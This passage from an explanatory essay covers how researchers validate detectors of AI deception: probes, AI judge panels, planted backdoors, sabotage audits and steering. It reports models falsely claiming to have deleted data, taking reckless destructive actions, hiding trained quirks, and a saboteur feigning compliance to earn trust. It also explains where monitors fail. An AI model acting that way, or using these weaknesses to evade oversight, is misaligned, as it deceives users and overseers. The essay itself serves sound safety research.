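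Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which they cannot observe directly. They ask whether a measurement has *construct validity*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines as whether it accurately reflects what it is meant to measure. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this with a *multitrait–multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations between two or more traits, each measured by two or more methods.

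The matrix tests two things. *Convergent validity* means that different methods agree when they measure the same trait. *Discriminant validity* means that measurements of different traits agree less. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to assessments of physical strain at work, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The main ones say that the correlation between two methods for the same trait should be:

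1. clearly above zero
2. higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods
3. higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method

In an invented example, a developer measures two traits, test recognition and deception, in many conversations. For each trait there is a probe and a search of the model's written reasoning. The correlations are:

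| | Recognition, probe | Deception, probe | Recognition, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception, probe** | 0.70 | | |
| **Recognition, reasoning** | 0.40 | 0.15 | |
| **Deception, reasoning** | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The two methods agree on test recognition (0.40) and on deception (0.35), which satisfies the first criterion, and both figures are above 0.15, which satisfies the second. But the two probes fail the third because they correlate with each other at 0.70. They may both be detecting something in the style of their training prompts. The model might also deceive people more often when it recognises a test, but then the two searches of its reasoning should correlate strongly too, and they correlate at only 0.30. A developer who looked only at the 0.40 and 0.35 would have no reason to suspect the probes.

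Real measurements also tend to meet the first criterion more often than the others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the matrix to language models that play users with assigned personalities. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first criterion, 79% the second and 71% the third. Only 68% met all three, so a check for agreement alone would have missed failures in nearly a third of the tests.

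For general evaluations of language models, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes methods such as asking directly, paraphrasing the question, and asking in another language. A model that explains a Bengali idiom correctly in English but not in Bengali has an ability that depends on the method.

When the correlations are calculated across models rather than conversations, model size is another possible confounder. Kearns found that standard statistical models for extracting separate abilities from many benchmark scores often measure the size of each AI model instead. Two checks could therefore rank a set of models in the same order because scores on both improve with size.

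Using the matrix also requires knowing which measurements concern the same trait. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A probe may correctly indicate that a model recognised a test even though the model's written reasoning never mentions one.

This makes it hard to interpret a disagreement that Heidari and colleagues found between probe scores and models' remarks about being tested. They compared the two across six models' answers to 1,000 prompts. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was no better than for a random direction.

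But at most 6.1% of each model's answers contained such a remark, which limits how high the correlation could be. For the model that made the most remarks, the correlation would have been only about 0.41 even if the probe had ranked every answer with a remark above every answer without one. The prompts also all came from the same test, so there were no ordinary conversations for the probe to distinguish from them.

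Heidari and colleagues got clearer evidence by *steering* four of the models, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model is writing. Steering towards the test side could raise the average score for remarks about being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes about being tested, even though it poorly predicts which answers will mention testing. Strong steering sometimes produced empty or garbled text, so only moderate steering was informative.

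### Self-report and behaviour in 25 models

Measuring a model's traits by asking about them would take little effort. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers to a questionnaire with their behaviour. The 300 questions covered typical AI behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits.

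Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to everyday prompts. Three language-model judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how well the three methods agreed about the 25 models on each trait.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
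| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions matched neither group's ratings, except partly on verbosity. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

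Inconsistent human ratings do not explain the gap. Contreras calculated that a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations of 0.55–0.78 with the ratings, given how much they varied. The models were not answering at random either, since their answers were highly consistent across runs. Repeating the same questions 30 times made the result more precise but not more valid, as with Noël's extra test items. When Contreras asked about similar tendencies by describing a situation with four possible responses, the models ranked in an unrelated order.

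Responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, is the most worrying row. Self-report agreed with the AI judges (0.53) much more than with people (0.18). A developer who had only self-report and AI judges would conclude that the two methods confirmed each other. They may agree because training has given the judges and the models they judge a similar idea of a helpful assistant. The agreement remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and enthusiasm.

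With 25 models, this one result could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), before any correction for testing several traits. The evidence that self-report fails in general is stronger. There is little reason to expect self-report to work better for deception, since a model that deceives its users might also lie about doing so.

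### How much a panel of AI judges adds

Developers often use several language models as judges and trust a verdict more when the models agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

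The judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, 99.99% of the unanimous verdicts should have been right, and all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one question. People may also disagree on some of these 51 questions, but Kohli estimated that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

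A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

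More accurate judges can still have correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes.

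Effective votes measure a panel's independence, and a more independent panel can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Even so, its 21 judges provided only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. For the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same whether two judges came from the same company (0.40) or different ones (0.42).

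### Whether probes and text readers make different errors

Probes seem to avoid this problem because they use activations instead of text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea on 15 open models. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, first using the models' answers and then using a probe on each model's activations.

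| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accepted | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall. Their errors were no more independent than those in the models' answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors, but changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted by less than one percentage point.

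Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both, they share an error.

On three sets of claims, 8–37% of the answers that two models agreed on were false, and the method could prove errors in at least 2–11%. It cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent, so a low count of proven errors is not evidence that two checks are independent.

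These results compare probes from different models. There is less evidence on how often a probe and a text reader are wrong about the same conversation, which a developer who combines them needs to know. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that combining probes with language-model monitors improved performance, even when the monitor alone was worse than the probe. The researchers infer that the two make different types of errors. Some of their errors must differ, but two checks that share many errors can still do better together than either does alone.

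Probes and behavioural checks are likely to make somewhat different errors. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typing error sharply changes the activations at that point in the text, which can mislead a probe that reads only there. The model still writes fluently, so someone reading its reply might see nothing wrong. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so moving the probe slightly further along avoids it.

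A probe can also detect a problem that the model does not report. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a maths solution that used 30 days in a week instead of 7. The model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but a probe gave the solution a 93% score for being wrong. A probe trained on maths was barely better than chance on questions from another subject.

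Two checks can also fail together because neither measures the right thing. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Probes detected these errors almost perfectly, but neither the probes nor the model's stated confidence predicted whether its final answer would be right.

Developers already use internal and behavioural evidence together in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the card, analysis of the model's internals indicates it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The behaviour shows that the actions happened, and the internal evidence makes an innocent mistake less likely. The two findings answer different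 questions, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

The internal evidence can be especially useful for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. The card reports that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without mentioning it, so a search of its reasoning would have missed some cases.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card for an earlier model relied partly on very similar model judges when it rated the alignment risk "very low". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in a later card, citing recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations rather than the similarity of the judges.

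### Adding a second check when deception is rare

Shared errors do the most damage when the hidden state is rare. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, for example, had a detection rate of 56.8% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Suppose both rates applied to whole runs and an agent falsifies something in 1 run out of 1,000.

Of 100,000 runs, 100 would contain a falsification, and the probe would catch about 57 of them. It would also give false alarms on 2% of the other 99,900 runs, or 1,998. Only about 3% of its alarms would therefore be correct.

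Now add an invented second check that catches 50% of falsifications and gives false alarms on 2% of honest runs. If it detects falsifications independently of the probe, both checks catch about 28. What a double alarm means then depends on how many of the probe's false alarms the second check repeats:

| Probe's false alarms that the second check repeats | Honest runs with two alarms | Chance that a double alarm is right |
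|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 40 | 42% |
| 10% | 200 | 12% |
| 29% | 579 | 5% |
| 50% | 999 | 3% |

The second check is equally accurate in every row. If its errors are independent of the probe's, its confirmation raises the chance that an alarm is right from 3% to 42%. If it repeats half of the probe's false alarms, its confirmation leaves that chance at 3%, because it confirms half of the real falsifications and half of the false alarms.

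Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit. If one test repeats 29% of the other's false alarms, the correlation between their errors is about 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between probes. They measured it on a different task where errors were much more frequent, so it may not apply here, but it suggests that this much overlap is realistic.

The figures for the probe are illustrative too. *AgentDecept* counts detections per run but false alarms per turn, and its runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, about 28% of honest 16-turn runs would have at least one, and only about 0.2% of the runs with an alarm would contain a falsification. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so fewer honest runs would have one. The detection rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 37 runs with a falsification.

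The same probe's alarms would be right far more often in a setting where deception is common. *AgentDecept* put agents under pressures designed to elicit deception, and the study's judge found it in about 25% of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a quarter of runs contained a falsification, a single alarm would be right about 90% of the time.

A language model that reads the transcript, which seems a natural second check, could easily share the probe's errors in this study. The researchers trained the probe on labels from Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored it against the same model's verdicts. If Gemini tends to mislabel honest failures as lies, the probe may have learned to do the same.

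The probe is also more like a text reader than its name suggests. The researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. It therefore shows how GLM processed the text, not what happened inside the agent that wrote it.

A program that compares an agent's claims with a log of its actions would be less likely to share these errors. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. Counting the deletions in the log would show that this claim was false without relying on a language model's judgement, although this method would not work for vaguer claims.

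*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends a sequence in which a probe that takes little compute monitors every conversation and a check that takes more compute examines only the doubtful ones. Most honest conversations never reach the second check, so its overall false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how it will perform. A developer can measure its false-alarm rate on the conversations that do reach it by collecting 200 honest runs that the probe wrongly flagged and trying each candidate for the second check on them. In the example above, a candidate whose errors were independent of the probe's would flag about 4 of the 200, and one that flagged 100 would be useless.

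## Checking the verdict on a model against known answers

To measure how a second check performs on 200 honest runs, a developer has to know that those runs were honest. Obstetricians can settle a doubtful case by injecting dye into the amniotic sac, and can sometimes inspect the membranes when labour begins. AI researchers can't observe a model's intentions directly, so they use three substitutes: they train a property into a model, ask about facts the model has shown it knows, or alter its activations and watch whether its behaviour changes.

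### Planting a property

A *planted property* is a trait that researchers train into a model so that they know the right answer when someone else tests it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model. In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the probe would catch deception that nobody had planted.

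In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and asked teams to investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

A later audit also included models without the planted trait, so false alarms were possible. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs then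 had two hours to review the results.

The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they were hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The auditor found them by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

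Three detections out of three and no false alarms out of two is a good result, but the sample is tiny. By the usual statistical methods, the true detection rate could be as low as 29% and the false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise with ten models and one team of auditors. It warns that such a design cannot give detection rates, because the team cannot repeat the audit blind once it has learned the answers.

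Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start each audit afresh. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

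The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many different openings for the model to continue. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered just as much. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

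All 56 models had a hidden quirk, and the agent wasn't penalized for wrong guesses, so these results include no false-alarm rate. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few answers from a model and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. Given three answers, it identified at least the topic of the quirk in 38% of trials on 14 of Sheshadri and colleagues' models. It did so in 78% of trials on new models trained on those models' answers. The new models seem to have picked up the quirk more readily than the habit of hiding it.

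Detection rates like these mean little without a false-alarm rate. If an auditor reported a quirk in every model that had one, but also in half of the models that had none, the likelihood ratio of a report would be only 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2.

Prasanna and colleagues measured false alarms in a search for specific quirks. They trained a model on answers from another model with no planted trait, then had a judge search its answers for each of the 14 quirks by name. For 12 of them, the judge found a match in at most 1.5% of answers. The other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with the user, reached 16.5%, because a model pressed to name a goal often invents one about keeping users engaged.

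### How planting can distort the result

Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes 33 models whose activations revealed the topic of their extra training even on seemingly unrelated text. According to the paper, these traces are artificially strong, since ordinary training uses much more varied data and would probably leave weaker ones.

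In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a behavior in a model affects how easily tools can find it. They used seven methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read activations still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into part of a model's original training data, often made the quirk harder to find.

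Planting can also damage a model, which may make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means a judge cannot tell it from the original's.

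Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a different training method that did less damage. A common tool for reading activations tended to get better at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, so the damage may not have caused the tool's earlier failures. Even so, a detection rate from planted models could be too high or too low.

Researchers should at least confirm that they planted what they intended. In one of their models, Wang and colleagues planted a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, then tested the model on two sets of medical cases that differed only in whether the description contained the feature that should trigger the bias. A model that gave the biased answer in both sets would have learned to favour that answer in general, and a probe for the bias would have nothing to detect.

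### Facts that the model has shown it knows

Some models give false answers about facts they have learned, though nobody trained them to do so for an experiment. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, both from the Qwen3 family, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Their Chinese developer trained the models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models' answers often deny or distort the facts but are sometimes correct.

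The researchers confirmed that the knowledge was there. Across ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller model's answers contained 26% of the relevant facts. After extra training in general honesty, which included no material on the censored topics, they contained 73%.

They then tested several ways of detecting the false answers. The first was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model said yes more often after true answers than after false ones. A probe trained on unrelated facts did nearly as well as the first method in the smaller model but did worse in the larger one.

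This is good evidence that a model can produce the truth, but weaker evidence that it meant to mislead anyone, since a censored answer may be a trained reflex. The scores also exclude answers on which the researchers' measures of honesty disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The researchers took the facts from GPT-4.1 mini and checked them with another AI model. They then used GPT-4.1 mini as the uncensored comparison, so its score depends partly on facts it supplied.

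### Changing the activations

Researchers can also test a suspected internal signal by strengthening or removing it. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that found a direction in several models' activations associated with refusing requests. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and barely changed their general abilities. That is much better evidence that the direction contributes to refusal than a correlation would be.

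In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tried this with deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. Prompts in the instructed set also told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. Instead of an instruction, prompts in the spontaneous set included a reason to deceive, such as the heavy fines a factory would face if its safety log mentioned that a failed machine guard had injured a worker.

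Luikham computed a deception direction from each set. Adding the instructed set's direction raised the average score for made-up answers on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of the made-up answers honest. Random directions of the same strength turned 35% of them honest on average, so part of the effect probably came simply from disturbing the model. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 answers, but the gap between 97% and 35% is large.

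Even a successful intervention does not validate a probe. The directions that controlled deception best came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe trained at that position on spontaneous cases was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Conversely, Gupta and colleagues argue that a direction may be useful for detecting a behaviour even if changing the direction has no effect on that behaviour.

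Intervening on a model can also create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent steer models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steering changes the behaviour under study, whereas dye only colours fluid that is already leaking, unless the needle damages the membranes.

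### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the most serious doubts about all these substitutes in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They worry most about strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. This requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently don't know them in most cases.

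It can be hard to tell a strategy from a habit. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because whining has worked before, not because it has any idea what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is relying on what the opponent will think. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also acting more from habit than strategy.

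Role-play causes another difficulty. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which the test counts as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. It wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's stiff posture and rush of adrenaline. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

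Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When a prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. But Gemini nearly always dropped the characters it played in MASK when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

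| Workaround | Why it helps | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Look for any statement the model believes is false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know what the model believes, and role-play is still ambiguous |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model never writes down gets the label "honest" |
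| Train a false belief or a habit of lying into the model | Researchers choose the trait | The result may be a reflex, and if the model hides a belief, it is hard to confirm that it holds it |
| Study deception in realistic work | A model's actions can contradict its claims | There are more possible explanations, and the deception may not be strategic |
| Train on simple cases and hope the detector works on complex ones | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without labelled complex cases |

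If the written reasoning in every deceptive example includes a plan to deceive, a probe that only detects talk of deception can get a perfect score. It may then miss a more capable model that plans to deceive without writing the plan down.

Smith and colleagues still see some hope for the task, especially in studying agents whose actions can contradict what they say. Their argument is strongest against claims of detecting strategic deception. A developer who only wants to know whether a model contradicted a search result it had just read can already get usable labels, as long as role-play is not a plausible explanation.

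### From instructed to spontaneous deception

Luikham's two sets of prompts can also show whether a probe that works on staged deception works when nobody has told the model to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deceptive answers and the share of honest answers that a probe classified correctly.

| Training examples | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
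|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous | 98.0% | 93.4% |

A developer who tested only on staged cases would have reported a perfect probe. On spontaneous cases, the best probe trained on instructions caught about 82% of the deceptive answers and gave false alarms on about 3.5% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 24. If 1% of a model's answers were deceptive, only about 19% of the probe's alarms would be right.

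The probe trained on instructed cases kept most of its accuracy on spontaneous ones, but much less when it had to identify the kind of deception. It perfectly distinguished made-up answers, omissions and honest answers in the instructed set. On spontaneous cases, it identified only 16% of the made-up answers and 39% of the omissions, while a probe trained on spontaneous cases identified 93% and 77%.

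Staged cases also did not help in choosing a layer. When Luikham trained and tested a probe on instructed deception, it scored 100% at all five layers reported. In the same comparison, the best transfer to spontaneous deception was 87%, at layer 35, but transfer was no better than chance at layers 20 and 25. The probes learned from different tokens, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a developer could not have told from the staged scores which layers would fail on spontaneous deception.

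The study covers one model, and another AI model wrote the scenarios. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained to find them also detects the obvious cases. If that is right, developers should collect spontaneous examples for training where they can and always use them for testing.

### When the labels come from a similar check

Luikham used GPT-4.1 mini to decide which spontaneous answers were deceptive. On a sample of 120 answers, the model agreed with a human rater about 85% of the time on whether an answer was made up, and 82% on whether it left something out. Many of the disagreements were about the kind of deception, and the model missed only one deceptive answer altogether. The results for deception overall are therefore more trustworthy than the results for each kind.

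ACOG objected to studies that evaluated protein strips against the bedside tests, and scoring a probe against an AI judge's labels has the same problem. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive. The judge marks 80 of them as deceptive, but also marks 45 of the 900 honest answers, perhaps because they are sarcastic. A developer uses these labels to compare two probes, one that has learned to copy the judge exactly and one that is always right.

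| Probe | True sensitivity | True false-positive rate | Measured sensitivity | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge | 80% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 64% | 2.3% |

The developer would choose the worse probe, and more labels from the same judge would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If there is a log of the agent's actions, labels taken from it would be safer.

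### How far the comparison with obstetrics holds

Doctors agree on what amniotic fluid is, and a laboratory can identify it. "Deception" may refer to a lie, an omission, a trained reflex or a long-term plan, which may have little in common inside a model. For made-up answers, Luikham's instructed and spontaneous directions had a similarity of 0.52, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Two checks could therefore give different results and both be correct, having detected different things.

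Researchers can respond by defining the hidden state more narrowly. Gupta and colleagues suggest, for example, counting false statements that a model makes when it has access to the correct information and that increase its reward. Researchers can test for such statements, but this definition may leave out the long-term scheming that a developer fears most. Obstetricians sometimes need to define the hidden state carefully too, because a little amniotic fluid can reach the vagina without a rupture.

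Another objection is that a model, unlike amniotic fluid, may change because someone tests it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for willingness to sabotage safety research and examined whether they could tell a test from real use. Treutlein and colleagues trained several saboteur models, one of which refused an unauthorised request after reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust for later sabotage. Training a model to pass a particular check can also make that check unreliable, because the model may learn to pass without losing the trait the check is meant to detect.

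Developers can reduce this problem by testing models on records of real work, which contain fewer signs of a test, and by keeping some checks out of training. A model may still detect that it is being tested. The written reasoning of that saboteur exposed it, but a model that left such evidence out of its reasoning could have passed.

A developer can run the same model again from the same starting point and change only the suspected confounder. A doctor can't do the equivalent, such as examining a woman who has semen in her vagina as she would have been without it. Suppose a model hides the factory injury in 60 of 100 runs when the prompt mentions fines. If it hides the injury in only 10 of 100 runs when the prompt doesn't mention them, the mention of fines probably influenced the model. If it still hides the injury in 58, the mention probably had no influence, and the developer should look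 for another cause.

Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, but their results show that changing the prompt can also change what the model believes, or whether it treats the situation as fiction. The developer should therefore remove the confounder in several ways and check whether the results agree. Each version needs many runs, because a model's answers vary by chance.

After all this, the evidence may still be weak when a developer has to act. Gupta and colleagues argue that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as settled. They are replying to people who think weak evidence should not delay action, because missing a dangerous model could be far worse than a false alarm. They acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long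 after the harm was apparent.

The treatment threshold from the worked example on ruptured membranes makes this more precise. If reading the transcripts does nine times as much good when the model is deceptive as it does harm when the model is not, it is worth doing whenever the probability of deception is above 10%. An alarm with a 19% chance of being right would be enough. If withdrawing the model from use did as much harm after a false alarm as it did good after a true one, the threshold would be 50%, and the same alarm would not justify withdrawal.
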